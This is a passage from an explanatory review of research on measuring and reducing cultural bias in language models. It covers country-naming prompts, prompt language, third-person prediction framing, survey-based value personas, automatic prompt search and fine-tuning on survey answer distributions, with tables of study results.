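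Across societies, the correlation between estimated and real ratings averaged only 0.23 to 0.33, depending on the model. The models did considerably better on kissing and flirting than on talking or reading, perhaps because people write more about behaviour that might seem vulgar. None of them reproduced the measured difference between Algeria and Saudi Arabia. A country prompt may therefore work for only some questions about the same country.

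Eriksson and colleagues also asked the models for ratings without naming a society. In three of the four models, these ratings were closest to the model's own estimates for the United States, and in the fourth the United States came second. They matched real Americans' ratings less distinctively, with the United States ranking between 4th and 24th closest of the 90 societies. A model's default ratings may therefore be closer to its estimates of Americans' ratings than to the ratings Americans actually give.

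### Five models and 107 countries

The best-known test of country prompts is the second half of the experiment by Tao and colleagues. They first placed five OpenAI models on the cultural map without naming a country. Then they asked each model the same ten questions for each of 107 countries and territories, telling it, for example, that it was "an average human being born in Thailand and living in Thailand". They again averaged over different wordings, and they recorded only each model's most probable answer.

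| Model | Average distance, no country | Average distance, country named | Reduction | Countries that came closer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2.39 | 2.11 | 12% | 80.4% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 3.35 | 2.83 | 16% | 72.6% |
| GPT-4 | 2.69 | 1.65 | 39% | 77.6% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 2.71 | 1.77 | 35% | 81.3% |
| GPT-4o | 2.42 | 1.57 | 35% | 71.0% |

With GPT-4 and later models, naming the country reduced the average distance by more than a third and improved the match for 71% to 81% of countries. The remaining distance was large. GPT-4o's average of 1.57 is about the distance between its default position and Uruguay's.

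The last two columns show how many countries the prompt helped and how large the average gain was. The prompt improved GPT-3's answers for four in five countries, but only slightly. It improved GPT-4o's answers for fewer countries, but the average gain was three times as large.

### Jordan and Finland

With no country named, GPT-4o's answers were farther from Jordan's than from any other country's, at a distance of 4.10. When the prompt named Jordan, the distance fell to 0.36, which is smaller than the distance between GPT-4o's default answers and those of the Netherlands. GPT-4o had evidently learned a good approximation of how Jordanians answer these ten questions, and one sentence in the prompt was enough to make it answer that way.

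Finland had been the closest country, at a distance of 0.20, but the distance rose to 2.43 when the prompt named Finland. A Finn who followed the usual advice to name the country would have received answers 12 times as far from those of other Finns. The next four largest increases were for Switzerland (0.45 to 2.48), Andorra (0.21 to 2.26), Luxembourg (0.59 to 2.72) and Taiwan (2.40 to 3.94).

The average hides this. For Jordan and Finland together, the average distance falls from 2.15 to 1.40, the same 35% improvement as for all 107 countries, even though the prompt made the answers for Finland much worse. Jordan's distance could fall by up to 4.10 and Finland's by at most 0.20, so countries that start far away dominate the average. For about 31 countries, the prompt brought GPT-4o's answers no closer or moved them further away. The average also gives Andorra the same weight as India, so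 it does not show what share of the world's people would get better answers.

### What may have gone wrong with Finland

Part of the explanation is that GPT-4o answered by default as an average human being, and those answers happened to be close to the Finns'. Naming Finland replaced them with GPT-4o's portrayal of a Finn, which could be wrong by any amount. But Finland's new distance was well above the average of 1.57, so losing a chance match probably doesn't fully explain the increase.

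GPT-4o may also have overshot, giving answers more secular or more self-expressive than those of real Finns. The distances cannot confirm this because they do not show which way the answers moved. If it did overshoot, one possible cause is a caricature of Finland in the training text. Another is the way Tao and colleagues collected the answers. Suppose 60% of a country's people say most people can be trusted. The country's position on the map reflects the 60%, but a model that has learned this figure exactly and must give a single answer will answer "can be trusted" every time, as if everyone agreed. If this happens on several questions, the model's position on the map will be well beyond the country's. The error would be smaller for a country where nearly everyone gives the same answer.

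Later evidence fits this second cause better. When Eriksson and colleagues asked for average ratings instead of single answers, the estimated differences between societies were less than half their real size. *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (Abels, Fernandez Domingos and colleagues, 2026) calculated the expected position of Google's Gemma 4 on the cultural map when it answered as an average person from a named country. That position consistently fell short of the country's real one, whereas models that had learned caricatures should have overshot it. But neither study included GPT-4o or asked about Finland under the conditions that Tao and colleagues used.

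The prompt's wording may also have contributed. Asking for a person "born in" and "living in" the same country excludes immigrants, who make up a large share of the population in Luxembourg, Andorra and Switzerland. That would hardly account for Finland. Taiwan needs a different explanation, because GPT-4o's default answers did not fit it to begin with. The model may have learned an inaccurate picture of how Taiwanese people answer.

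### Newer models and another questionnaire

Eren, Cook and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Programming for Cultural Bias and Alignment of Large Language Models*, repeated the experiment on five open models with a shorter prompt, "You are a citizen of" followed by the country. The average distance fell for all five. Llama 3.3 improved most, from 2.22 to 0.97. The other four started between 2.79 and 3.15 and ended between 1.69 and 2.01.

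The researchers then had a program write many versions of the instruction and keep the one that worked best for a set of countries. On countries outside that set, the most successful method beat the simple sentence for four of the models and cut Llama 4's average distance from 2.01 to 0.82, but it did worse than the simple sentence for Llama 3.3 (1.35 against 0.97). The gains again differed greatly between countries. For GPT-OSS-120B, OpenAI's larger open model, the optimised prompt reduced the distance by 4.29 for Jordan and 0.14 for the United States.

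The results are weaker on Hofstede's questionnaire. For *The American Ghost in the Machine*, James Luther and Donald Brown gave its 24 questions to eight models, 50 times with no country and 50 times for each of six countries. The answers yield a score on each of Hofstede's six dimensions, and the distance from a country is the sum of the six differences. This table adds up each model's distances from all six countries:

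| Model | No country | Country named | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 1,234 | 931 | −25% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 1,037 | 792 | −24% |
| GPT-5 | 1,174 | 1,006 | −14% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 1,215 | 1,050 | −14% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1,011 | 896 | −11% |
| GPT-4 | 710 | 668 | −6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 1,015 | 978 | −4% |
| Llama 3.1 | 699 | 962 | +38% |

Seven of the eight models improved, but the combined distance fell by only 10%. The distance fell by 22% for India, 19% for Japan, 17% for China and 13% for the United States, but rose by 4% for Iran and 14% for France. The paper's percentages differ from these because it divides by the distance measured when the prompt names the country.

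When the models answered as French people, all eight gave answers closer to the United States than to France. Five of them were closer to the United States when they answered as French people than when they answered as Americans. DeepSeek V3.1's distance from the United States was 52 by default, 60 when it answered as a French person and 98 when it answered as an American. Its default answers fitted the United States best, and naming that country made the match worse, as naming Finland did for GPT-4o.

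The scoring exaggerates small changes, however. The formula for individualism is:

IDV = 35(m04 − m01) + 35(m09 − m06) + C

Each m is the average answer, on a scale from 1 ("of utmost importance") to 5, to a question about how important it is that an ideal job leaves time for personal life (m01), is secure (m04), is interesting (m06) or has the respect of family and friends (m09). A one-step change in any one average changes the score by 35 points. GPT-5's individualism score was 78 by default and 13 when it answered as an Iranian, and this 65-point difference amounts to fewer than two steps in total across the four questions. The researchers also had to choose the constant C. A different choice would shift every model's score by the same amount and could change which country a model is nearest to.

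### Moving closer and moving in the right direction

When GPT-5 answered as an Iranian, its scores across all six dimensions changed by a total of 300 points, but its distance from Iran's scores rose slightly, from 201.6 to 202.7. Luther and Brown conclude that GPT-5 and GPT-4.1 "appear to have moved too far". A large change in a model's scores is therefore not evidence that naming a country corrected its bias. In *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026) report the size of each change separately from any movement towards the survey answers.

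Even a smaller distance from a country on the cultural map can mislead. *Prompt and Prejudice* (2026), a Princeton senior thesis on eight models and eight countries, measures separately whether a model moves closer to the country and whether it moves in the right direction. Naming the country often reduced the distance, but very unevenly, and the two measures sometimes disagreed.

Geometry shows how they can come apart. Suppose that a country is a distance D from the model's default position, and that the prompt moves the answers by a distance s, at an angle θ to the straight line towards the country. The new distance d is then:

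d² = D² + s² − 2Ds·cos θ

The answers end up closer only if s is less than 2D·cos θ. For Jordan, D was 4.10, so a one-unit move 80 degrees off the correct direction would still count as an improvement, reducing the distance to 4.05. For Finland, D was 0.20, so even a move in exactly the right direction would make the match worse if it was longer than 0.40, and GPT-4o's answers moved by at least 2.23. It is therefore easier for countries like Jordan than for countries like Finland to count toward the share that came closer.

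Sometimes a model's answers move the wrong way because it misreads the answer scale. Wang (2026), in *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes*, gave two small open models 42 questions from the European Social Survey, mostly using number scales with unlabelled ends. On 13 questions the scale was reversed, so that a low number meant strong agreement, for example. Adding the country's name to a full description of the respondent improved the ranking of countries on only one of these 13, compared with 27 of the other 29. On whether gay men and lesbians should be free to live as they wish, one model ranked the 30 countries almost backwards (r = −0.82). When Wang labelled both ends of the scale in words, adding the country's name helped on eight of the ten reversed questions in the main comparison, which suggests that the unlabelled scales had hidden some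 of the model's knowledge of the countries.

### Someone has to name the country

In all these experiments, the researchers told the model which country to represent. In everyday use, few people state their nationality when they ask for advice. A developer who wants to add it automatically has to guess, and a guess based on the account's location would be wrong for a Finn working in Dubai.

Indirect clues about a person's country are not a dependable substitute for naming it. *Prompt and Prejudice* also tested people's names, which influenced the answers, but less reliably than naming the country did. Veselovsky and colleagues had success with local words, but on factual questions, where the model only had to recognise which country was meant. Pourdavood found that Claude's advice hardly changed even when users said where they were writing from.

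Naming the wrong country can be worse than naming none. When Wang put a wrong country in every respondent's description, the median correlation with the respondents' real countries was 0.34 on the questions with ordinary scales, compared with 0.40 when the description named no country.

### A country is not a person

A country prompt describes a population, but many users would apply it to an individual. In Wang's study, adding the country to a respondent's age and gender raised the median correlation between simulated and real country averages from −0.03 to 0.52. Within a country, though, the median correlation between the simulated answers and those of the people they were supposed to represent was at most 0.028, while a simple regression on five demographic facts reached 0.21. Larger models may do better, but a more accurate national average would not by itself help predict how people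 within a country differ.

Naming the country can also make a model's writing more stereotyped. When Veselovsky and colleagues named a country in their prompts for short stories, the stories were more alike than those written without one, and a model acting as judge rated them more stereotypical. *From Anger to Joy* (2025) asked models to describe the emotions of people of different nationalities and give reasons. One model attributed "heated discussions" among Indians to cultural and family expectations. An Indian user who only wanted advice suited to life in India could reasonably object to that stereotype.

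A model may not be the best source even for national averages. Wang compared the simulated averages with a simple estimate, the average of the other countries in the same region. On a scale from 0 to 1, the typical error was 0.056 for the regional average and 0.180 for the model, and the regional average was more accurate on 41 of the 42 questions.

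## Changing the language, the framing or the detail of the prompt

Besides naming a country in the prompt, someone who cannot retrain a model can write the prompt in the local language, ask the model to predict people's answers instead of answering as one of them, or describe the respondent in more detail. Each of these has helped in some tests, but using the local language has been the least reliable.

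### English and Chinese

People in China wrote much of the Chinese text that models learn from, so asking a question in Chinese might produce answers more typical of people in China. Lu, Song and Zhang (2025), in *Cultural tendencies in generative AI*, tested this with OpenAI's GPT and the Chinese company Baidu's ERNIE. They ran each psychological measure 100 times in each language on GPT-4 and ERNIE 3.5, according to Dolan (2026), in *A simple language switch can make AI models behave significantly differently*.

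In one task, the models showed how close a person is to relatives or colleagues by choosing between pairs of circles with different degrees of overlap. In others, they judged whether someone's behaviour came from their personality or their situation, and how likely two fighting kindergarteners were to become lovers as adults. When prompted in Chinese, the models chose more overlap, put more weight on the situation and expected more change. Psychologists associate all three tendencies with East Asian respondents. The effects were medium to large by the standards of behavioural science.

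The language also affected practical advice. MIT Sloan's *Generative AI isn't culturally neutral, research finds* describes a test in which GPT advised an insurance company on two slogans. It leaned towards the one about "your family's future" when prompted in Chinese and the one about "your peace of mind" when prompted in English.

Sun and Wang (2025), in *The fragility of "cultural tendencies" in LLMs*, dispute these findings. They wrote similar tasks and tested eight newer models, including GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek V3 and a later version of ERNIE. Their four main experiments had between 30 and 60 items each, while the original study had, by their count, only 4 to 12 per task. None of the experiments showed an overall effect of language, though a few models responded to it in particular tasks, including GPT in two.

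Asking the same few questions 100 times measures the answers to those questions precisely, but it doesn't show that other questions would give the same result. Sun and Wang's larger set of items is better in this respect, but their test of how models explain behaviour told the models to respond as an "average Chinese person" in both languages, which could easily hide an effect of language. They also had to write their own items because Lu's team had not released the originals. Together, the two studies suggest that language can change a model's answers, but that the effect depends heavily on the model and the task.

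### Language compared with naming the country

A shift towards interdependence may still be too small or too large to match Chinese people's answers. Luther and Brown (2025), in *DeepSeek's WEIRD Behavior*, measured the match directly. They gave six models Hofstede's questionnaire in English and simplified Chinese, 20 times under each condition, and used the same distance measure as *The American Ghost in the Machine*. The table gives the models' rounded distances from China.

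| Model | English | Chinese | English, "from China" | Chinese, "from China" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 128 | 228 | 161 | 230 |
| GPT-4o | 216 | 186 | 115 | 122 |
| GPT-4.1 | 240 | 89 | 161 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 223 | 213 | 164 | 149 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 299 | 234 | 177 | 243 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 245 | 196 | 171 | 222 |
| Total | 1,350 | 1,145 | 948 | 1,059 |

Switching the prompt to Chinese reduced the total distance from China by 15%, while naming China in an English prompt reduced it by 30%. Doing both reduced it by only 22%. Without GPT-4.1, the reduction from switching to Chinese alone would have been about 5%. But GPT-4 moved much farther from China when prompted in Chinese.

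When a Chinese prompt told DeepSeek V3 to answer as an average person from China, the distance between its answers and those of the United States was 63, the smallest in the study. Hofstede's scoring exaggerates small changes, but writing the prompt in Chinese clearly did not make this model's answers more Chinese.

*LLMs and Cultural Values* (2025), a larger study by Ayla Rigouts Terryn and Bram Bulté, put 63 questions from Hofstede's questionnaire and the World Values Survey to ten models in 11 languages, with first-language speakers correcting the translations. It also found that naming a country's cultural perspective improved the match with people's answers more than using the matching language did. Doing both was no better than naming the perspective in English. Even then, the models remained biased towards the values of the Netherlands, Germany, the United States and Japan.

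The language of the prompt can also shift different models in opposite directions. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* compared advice in English and in the user's own language, with the user's country stated both times. The local language moved Claude's advice further towards family and community, but moved Gemini's towards individual autonomy. In all three models tested, the stated country influenced the advice more than the language did.

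The language of a prompt and the country it mentions can shift the same model's answers in opposite directions. In *Language and cultural prompts influence large language models' responses*, GPT-4o rated the depression of a person described in a short text. The average rating was higher in English than in Chinese (68.2 against 66.7), but also higher for a person living in China than for one living in the United States (68.6 against 66.3). Writing the prompt in Chinese instead of saying that the person lived in China would therefore have lowered the rating when it should have raised it. *Somatic in the East, Psychological in the West?* (2025) compared how models and people from different cultures express symptoms of depression, and found that using the local language brought the models closer to the people in 15 of 30 settings.

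### A language shared by several countries

Many languages do not identify a single country. A question in Spanish could come from Mexico, Colombia or Argentina, and one in English from Kenya or Britain. If the answers of two countries that share a language are a distance D apart, any single answer must be at least D/2 from them on average, because its distances from the two cannot add up to less than D. Even a model that could reproduce each country's answers exactly could not do better unless the prompt identified the country.

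Even prompting in a language spoken mainly in one country doesn't reliably make a model reflect that country's views. Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale (2025), in *Multilingual != Multicultural*, tested three of Google's Gemma models and three of OpenAI's in Danish, Dutch, English and Portuguese. Without naming a country, they told each model to imagine surveying random people on a topic, and counted how many of the invented respondents were in favour. They then checked whether the results matched Americans' views better than those of people in the countries where the language is spoken. By this measure, all six models leaned towards the United States in English, five did in Dutch, three in Danish and none in Portuguese.

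Gemma models that performed better in a language also matched its speakers' values better. Among OpenAI's models this was true only in English, and in Dutch better performance went with a poorer match. The best correlations with people's values were only about 0.4. The models' answers were also inconsistent, which limited how well they could match anyone's values.

*MSQA* (2026) tested 21 models on 1,064 factual questions written natively in 11 language groups, and found that a model could be strong in a language but much weaker on facts about the cultures that use it. Adding documents from a search to the prompt helped only to a limited and uneven extent with obscure facts.

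### Predicting an answer instead of giving one

The framing of the request has a clearer effect. Wedgwood and colleagues compared four framings on GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B. They used 101 questions from the World Values Survey and 13 language-country pairs: Arabic (Egypt, Jordan and Morocco), English (Britain, Kenya and the United States), Spanish (Argentina, Colombia and Mexico), French (Canada), Hindi (India), Russian (Russia) and Chinese (China).

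The first framing was simply the question in the local language. The other three added one sentence, also in that language. In English, these sentences were:

- "I am from Jordan." (the user's country)
- "Answer as if you are from Jordan." (a persona)
- "How do you think someone from Jordan would answer?" (a third-person prediction)

For each question, the researchers calculated two numbers:

alignment = d(B, H) − d(R, H)

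shift = d(R, B)

B is the model's answer to the plain question in English, R is its answer under the framing being tested, and H is the distribution of answers from people interviewed in that language and country. For the language-only framing, H covers everyone interviewed in the language. The distance d runs from 0 to 1. It is the normalised Wasserstein distance for ordered answers and total variation distance for most others. Positive alignment means that the framing brought the model closer to people's answers, while shift measures how far it moved in any direction. These are the average alignment scores:

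| Framing | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3-235B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language only | −0.005 | −0.010 | 0.012 | −0.034 |
| User's country | 0.007 | 0.018 | 0.038 | −0.007 |
| Persona | 0.031 | 0.019 | 0.059 | 0.020 |
| Third-person prediction | 0.073 | 0.019 | 0.075 | 0.034 |

Using the local language alone made the match slightly worse for three of the four models. Third-person prediction worked best for every model except Claude, for which the three country framings were almost equal. For GPT-5.4, prediction reduced the average distance by about a fifth, from 0.343 to 0.270. Prediction did better than the persona in all 13 language-country pairs for GPT-5.4 and Gemini, in 11 for Qwen and in 7 for Claude.

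Alignment cannot exceed shift, so dividing alignment by shift gives the share of the change in a model's answers that was in the right direction. For GPT-5.4, that share was 4% when the user stated their country, 16% with the persona prompt and 28% with the prediction prompt. The prediction prompt also changed the model's answers more than the other two did.

One reason may be that the model answers a different question under each framing. With "I am from Jordan", it has information about the user but is still asked for its own view. With a persona, it has to invent a character and answer in the first person as that character. With a prediction, it estimates what other people think, which can be checked against a survey. Post-training may also make a model less likely to say in the first person that men make better political leaders, without stopping it from reporting that many people in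 a country think so. Wedgwood and colleagues did not test these explanations. They may also have underestimated the benefit of prediction, because all their prompts, including the third-person one, instructed the model to choose the option closest to "your view" if it was unsure.

Much of the remaining distance of 0.270 could be unavoidable, because each model gave only one answer to each question. In the earlier four-option example of Wasserstein distance, the best single answer was 0.27 from the human distribution, so even a model that knew the exact percentages could not have scored better. Asking each model for percentages would remove this limit.

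Refusals make the models harder to compare. Gemini had the highest alignment score but gave usable answers to only 79% of questions under the prediction framing, compared with 97% for GPT-5.4. It refused most often in Arabic. Its score therefore excludes about a fifth of the questions, which may well have been harder than the rest.

### Countries and topics that stayed hard

Prediction helped most for countries whose values differ noticeably from the models' defaults. Jordan had the largest gain for three of the four models, and Egypt, India, China, Kenya and Colombia also had good gains. GPT-5.4 gained only 0.010 for Britain, 0.018 for Canada and 0.025 for the United States, and Qwen's answers moved further from those of people in all three countries. Improving the match there requires small changes on particular questions, but the models tended to make larger, less selective ones.

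Prediction improved alignment most on questions about religion and science, by 0.187 for both GPT-5.4 and Qwen and by 0.175 for Gemini. The models also did fairly well on gender roles and on the importance of work and material security, although they differed in which of these improved most.

Answers about trust in institutions, fair elections and accountability for corruption remained hard to predict. GPT-5.4 greatly overestimated how far trust in India exceeds the world average, and missed the very high trust that people in China report. It also predicted that several low-trust countries would be closer to average than they were. A model can infer from general text that Jordanians are more religious than Swedes, but predicting confidence in the courts requires more specific knowledge of a country. GPT-5.4 also overestimated Latin Americans' optimism about science, which suggests that a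 model can make errors for one region even on a topic that seems familiar.

Switching to a regional model did not help. Wedgwood and colleagues tested Jais for Arabic, YandexGPT for Russian and Airavata for Hindi. Under the prediction framing, Jais scored −0.022, while the four larger models scored between 0.036 and 0.121 on the same countries. Airavata scored highest of the three, at 0.031, about the same as Claude but far below GPT-5.4's 0.093. All three are older or much smaller than the leading models, so the test does not show that a large model built for one region would fail.

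### Personas built from survey answers

Every framing so far relies on what the model learned about a country in training. Abels and colleagues instead put information about real people into the prompt. They had a language model turn each possible answer to the cultural map's ten questions into a sentence beginning with "You". They then sampled respondents from a country's survey data and combined the ten sentences that matched each person's answers. Each combination is a value persona, which describes what someone believes instead of their age or occupation.

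The researchers asked models 35 other survey questions under each persona and averaged the probabilities:

P(r | q) = (1/N) Σ p(r | q, π_n)

Here p(r | q, π_n) is the probability that the model gives answer r to question q under persona π_n, and N is the number of personas. They tested 12 models on Britain and nine countries near the edges of the cultural map, including Ghana, Jordan, Japan and Sweden. For most combinations of model and country, value personas produced smaller errors than a country prompt or personas based on demographic facts. The gains were largest for countries that models usually represent badly, such as Ghana. A fairly small number of personas gave much of the benefit.

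A model told that someone opposes homosexuality may infer that the person is conservative about everything. Descriptions written to discourage such inferences gave clearly smaller errors than those that only stated the view. Describing the person's values in full sentences also worked better than giving the model their raw survey answers as examples. Once a persona included these values, adding its nationality made only a modest difference.

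Abels and colleagues also varied the general instruction in a country prompt, including a version that asked for a prediction. The wording had little effect, and the best version told the model to answer as someone living in the country and to adopt that person's values. This seems to conflict with Wedgwood and colleagues' finding that asking for a prediction works better. However, Abels and colleagues used a different method, reading the probabilities of all the answers, so asking for a prediction may help most when a model has to give a single answer.

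Even with value personas, the simulated answers varied much less than people's. The usual way to add variation is to raise the temperature T, a setting that flattens the probabilities, but this also tends to pull the average towards the middle of the scale. Abels and colleagues therefore used a second term to restore the average:

q_k ∝ p_k^(1/T) × exp(β r_k)

Here p_k is the original probability of option k, r_k is its number on the scale and q_k is the new probability. T controls the spread, and the method chooses β so that the average stays the same. In this invented example, T is 2:

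| Answer | Original | Flattened only | Flattened, average restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 8% | 6% |
| 2 | 18% | 24% | 20% |
| 3 | 60% | 43% | 44% |
| 4 | 20% | 25% | 30% |
| Average | 2.98 | 2.85 | 2.98 |
| Standard deviation | 0.68 | 0.88 | 0.86 |

The researchers chose T for each question using people's answers to the other questions. The calibrated distributions came much closer to the human ones. By design, the calibration could not correct a wrong average.

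The method needs individual survey answers from the country and access to the model's probabilities, so it cannot help with a population that nobody has surveyed. Individual items could also worsen results, as the question about order, prices and free speech did for Colombia and Puerto Rico, though it improved them for Japan and Sweden. Abels and colleagues warn that better national figures do not imply accurate predictions for individuals. They compared value personas only with other prompts. A regression on the same ten answers would be a useful further test, because if it did equally well, the language model would be adding little to the survey data.

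### Letting a program write the prompt

An automatic search for a better prompt also needs survey data, but not necessarily from the country of interest. Eren and colleagues, whose best search beat a simple country prompt for four of five open models, used DSPy, a software library that optimises the wording of prompts. One model proposes instructions, and the program scores each one by how close it brings the model under test to a set of countries on the cultural map. The researchers searched on 80% of the countries and tested the result on the other 20%, rotating until every country had been in the test group.

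The study compared two search methods. COPRO rewrites an instruction over several rounds, keeping the best version each time. MIPROv2 tries a wider range of instructions, can add worked examples, and uses earlier scores to decide which combinations to test next. The study ran each method with a small model (1 billion parameters) and a large one (120 billion) proposing the instructions.

This gave 20 searches, four for each of the five target models. Only 8 of the 20 produced a prompt that beat the handwritten one, and one of those did so by less than 0.01. MIPROv2 with the large proposer was by far the best combination, producing four of the eight. For Gemma 3, it reduced the average distance from 2.01 to 1.50, while the other three searches increased it to between 2.18 and 2.40. For Llama 3.3, the handwritten prompt beat all four searches. A search with a capable proposer is therefore worth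 trying, but its result needs to be compared with the handwritten prompt.

Because the search minimises an average, it can select a prompt that makes results worse for some countries if it improves them more for others. Eren and colleagues found that difficult cases remained. They tested the prompts on new countries, but with the same ten questions, in English. A prompt that works on those questions might not help with questions about courts or taxes.

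### Which prompt to try first

These results suggest a different starting point for each purpose:

| Purpose | Prompt to try first | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Estimating opinion in a country | Ask what percentage of people there would choose each answer | The average of neighbouring countries is as accurate |
| Simulating varied respondents | Value personas from a national survey, with calibrated spread | The spread ratio is far from 1, or the wrong opinions go together |
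| Covering many countries | A one-sentence country prompt, then an automatic search | The new prompt does worse on countries left out of the search |
| Advising a person | The person's own language, with their country and relevant circumstances stated | The advice ignores local conditions or falls back on stereotypes |

The first suggestion combines third-person prediction with stated percentages, two methods that worked well in separate studies. An English prompt is a reasonable start for the first three purposes, since using the local language in a prompt that already names the country has brought no consistent gain. For advice, the local language lets the person read the answer, but the prompt should still state where they live.

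To check any of these prompts for a survey task, a user needs questions that people in the country have already answered and that were not used to write the prompt. The user then runs them with no country named, with the right country and with a wrong one, and calculates alignment and shift for each question, counting refusals separately. A large shift with alignment near zero means the prompt is changing the answers without correcting them. If the wrong country's name works as well as the right one, the model is probably not using specific knowledge of the country.

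Each topic also needs a separate check, since a model can do well on religion and badly on trust in the courts. If several framings fail on the same topic, and the model does no better when asked for percentages, it probably lacks the information, which will have to come from new data.

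## Fine-tuning on survey answers

Fine-tuning on survey results can give a model information it lacks about what people in a country think. Its answers about Ethiopians, for example, then no longer depend only on text written mostly by non-Ethiopians. In experiments with open models, fine-tuning brought predictions closer to people's real answers, even for countries missing from the fine-tuning data. But most of the gain remained when the researchers named the wrong country, and an attempt to correct one model's answers for Americans made its answers for Chinese people much worse.

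### From survey results to a training example

Cao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Specializing Large Language Models to Simulate Survey Response Distributions for Global Populations*, trained models to predict what share of a country's people would choose each answer to a survey question. Each training example consists of a country, a question with lettered options, and the World Values Survey percentages for each option. One example asks how someone from Andorra would answer "How interested would you say you are in politics?" The prompt ends where the answer's letter would come next, so the model's probabilities for the next token serve as its prediction.

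The model produces a score z for each letter, and the training program converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

p_i = e^(z_i) / Σ e^(z_j)

The program then calculates the loss, the number that training tries to make as small as possible. Here it is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the survey's shares, h, and the model's probabilities, p:

loss = Σ h_i × log(h_i / p_i)

The loss is zero when the two match, and it grows quickly when the model gives very little probability to an answer that many people chose. The slope of the loss with respect to each score is p_i − h_i, the model's error on that option. Training lowers an option's score when the model gives it too much probability and raises the score when the model gives it too little. The table uses the real answers from Andorra and invented starting probabilities, which give a loss of 0.64.

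| Interest in politics | Andorrans | Model | p − h | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very | 15.2% | 5% | −0.10 | rises |
| Somewhat | 29.0% | 80% | +0.51 | falls |
| Not very | 28.3% | 10% | −0.18 | rises |
| Not at all | 27.5% | 5% | −0.23 | rises |

The program adjusts the parameters to move the scores in these directions, then repeats this for thousands of other country-question pairs.

Kullback–Leibler divergence ignores the order of the answers, but this matters less when it is used as a training loss than when it is used to measure bias, because an exact match brings every measure of distance to zero. Cao and colleagues got worse results in all five of their tests when they used the Wasserstein distance as the loss instead.

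A simpler method is to train the model on each group's most common answer. In Andorra that is "somewhat interested". The model would reach zero loss only by giving that answer a probability of 100%, although 71% of Andorrans chose something else. *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data* (Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues, 2025) compared the two methods on American surveys, using a 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. The average normalised Wasserstein distance was 0.173 before training, 0.163 after training on the most common answers, and 0.106 after training on the full shares. Survey training can also narrow the range of opinion a model expresses, which *The Limits of Simulated Societies* (2026) examines.

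Training on shares requires control over the loss, which a company's fine-tuning service may not offer. Suh and colleagues found a good substitute in repeating each question 100 times, with answers in the same proportions as people had given them. This method reached a distance of 0.107. It takes far more computation than training on the shares directly, but needs only ordinary examples of questions and answers.

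### Training a small addition to the model

Adjusting all of a model's parameters takes a lot of memory, so these studies use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original parameters alone and trains a small addition to them. Much of a language model consists of matrices, large tables of numbers that transform one list of numbers into another. LoRA replaces a matrix W with:

W′ = W + (α/r) × B × A

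If W has d rows and d columns, then B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and d columns, where r is a small number called the rank. Training changes only A and B, while α is a fixed setting that scales the addition. With d = 4,096 and r = 8, W contains 16.8 million numbers, while A and B together contain about 65,500, or 0.4% as many. Suh and colleagues applied LoRA with this rank to two matrices in every layer of the model. For the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, that means training about 4 million numbers, or 0.06% of the total.

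However, the addition can change each matrix in only r independent directions. That may be enough for a broad adjustment, such as spreading probability over more answers, but it may be less suitable for storing many unrelated facts about 60 countries.

The trained addition, or adapter, is a small file that a developer can remove or exchange, so it's possible to train one adapter per country or one for all of them. Cao and colleagues chose a single adapter, so the prompt still has to name the country. Their method makes prompts that name a country work better, but it doesn't give the model, for example, a Kenyan outlook by default.

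### New countries, new questions and another survey

Cao and colleagues trained seven models on 6,841 examples covering 46 countries and 150 questions. They tested the models on eight African countries, 11 countries with medium-sized economies, and a block of questions left out of training. As a control, they replaced the country in each prompt with another chosen at random. The table gives the average normalised Wasserstein distance over five combinations of countries and questions.

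| Model | Before training | After training, wrong country | After training, right country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 1.5, 7B | 0.098 | 0.082 | 0.078 |
| Vicuna 1.5, 13B | 0.095 | 0.080 | 0.071 |
| Llama 3, 8B, base | 0.101 | 0.081 | 0.075 |
| Llama 3, 8B, assistant | 0.136 | 0.076 | 0.067 |
| Qwen distilled from DeepSeek, 7B | 0.109 | 0.085 | 0.081 |
| Qwen distilled from DeepSeek, 14B | 0.100 | 0.082 | 0.075 |
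| Qwen distilled from DeepSeek, 32B | 0.110 | 0.082 | 0.078 |

Training reduced the distance by 20% to 29% for six of the models and by 51% for the assistant version of Llama 3. But 63% to 88% of each model's gain remained when the prompt named the wrong country. This is partly because people in many countries answer a question in similar ways, so the wrong country's answers are often close to the right ones. The models had also learned how people in general spread their answers over the options. Assistants often give nearly all the probability to one answer letter, which probably explains why Llama 3's assistant version started so far behind its base version and gained so much more.

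The rest of the gain did depend on the country. Before training, naming the wrong country barely changed the models' accuracy. After training, it increased the distance by about 0.006 on average. The models had therefore learned to make some use of the country's name. This accounts for a small part of the improvement, but it is the part that matters most to someone who wants answers specific to Kenya.

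The Llama and Vicuna models did better with new countries than with new questions. On questions from the training set, fine-tuning cut the distance between the assistant version of Llama 3 and the eight African countries by 57%, from 0.139 to 0.060. On new questions it cut the distance by 37%, from 0.126 to 0.080. When a question is in the training set, the model has been trained on answers to it from 46 other countries, and can do fairly well by giving something like their average. The researchers report that simpler methods, such as finding the most similar training examples, generally did worse than fine-tuning. The Qwen models showed no consistent difference between new countries and new questions.

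The new questions came from the last part of the survey, which is mostly about politics. The researchers used the 35 questions on religion and ethics only to check the models during development, so their main results don't cover the questions that separate countries most clearly, such as how important God is and whether homosexuality is justifiable.

The gains also appeared on a different survey, the Pew Research Center's Global Attitudes Survey. Before fine-tuning, the most probable answer from the assistant version of Llama 3 matched a country's most common answer on 45% to 47% of questions, depending on the set of countries. After fine-tuning, it matched on 56% to 57%. This is good evidence that the model learned more than the wording of one questionnaire, although it still missed on more than 40% of questions.

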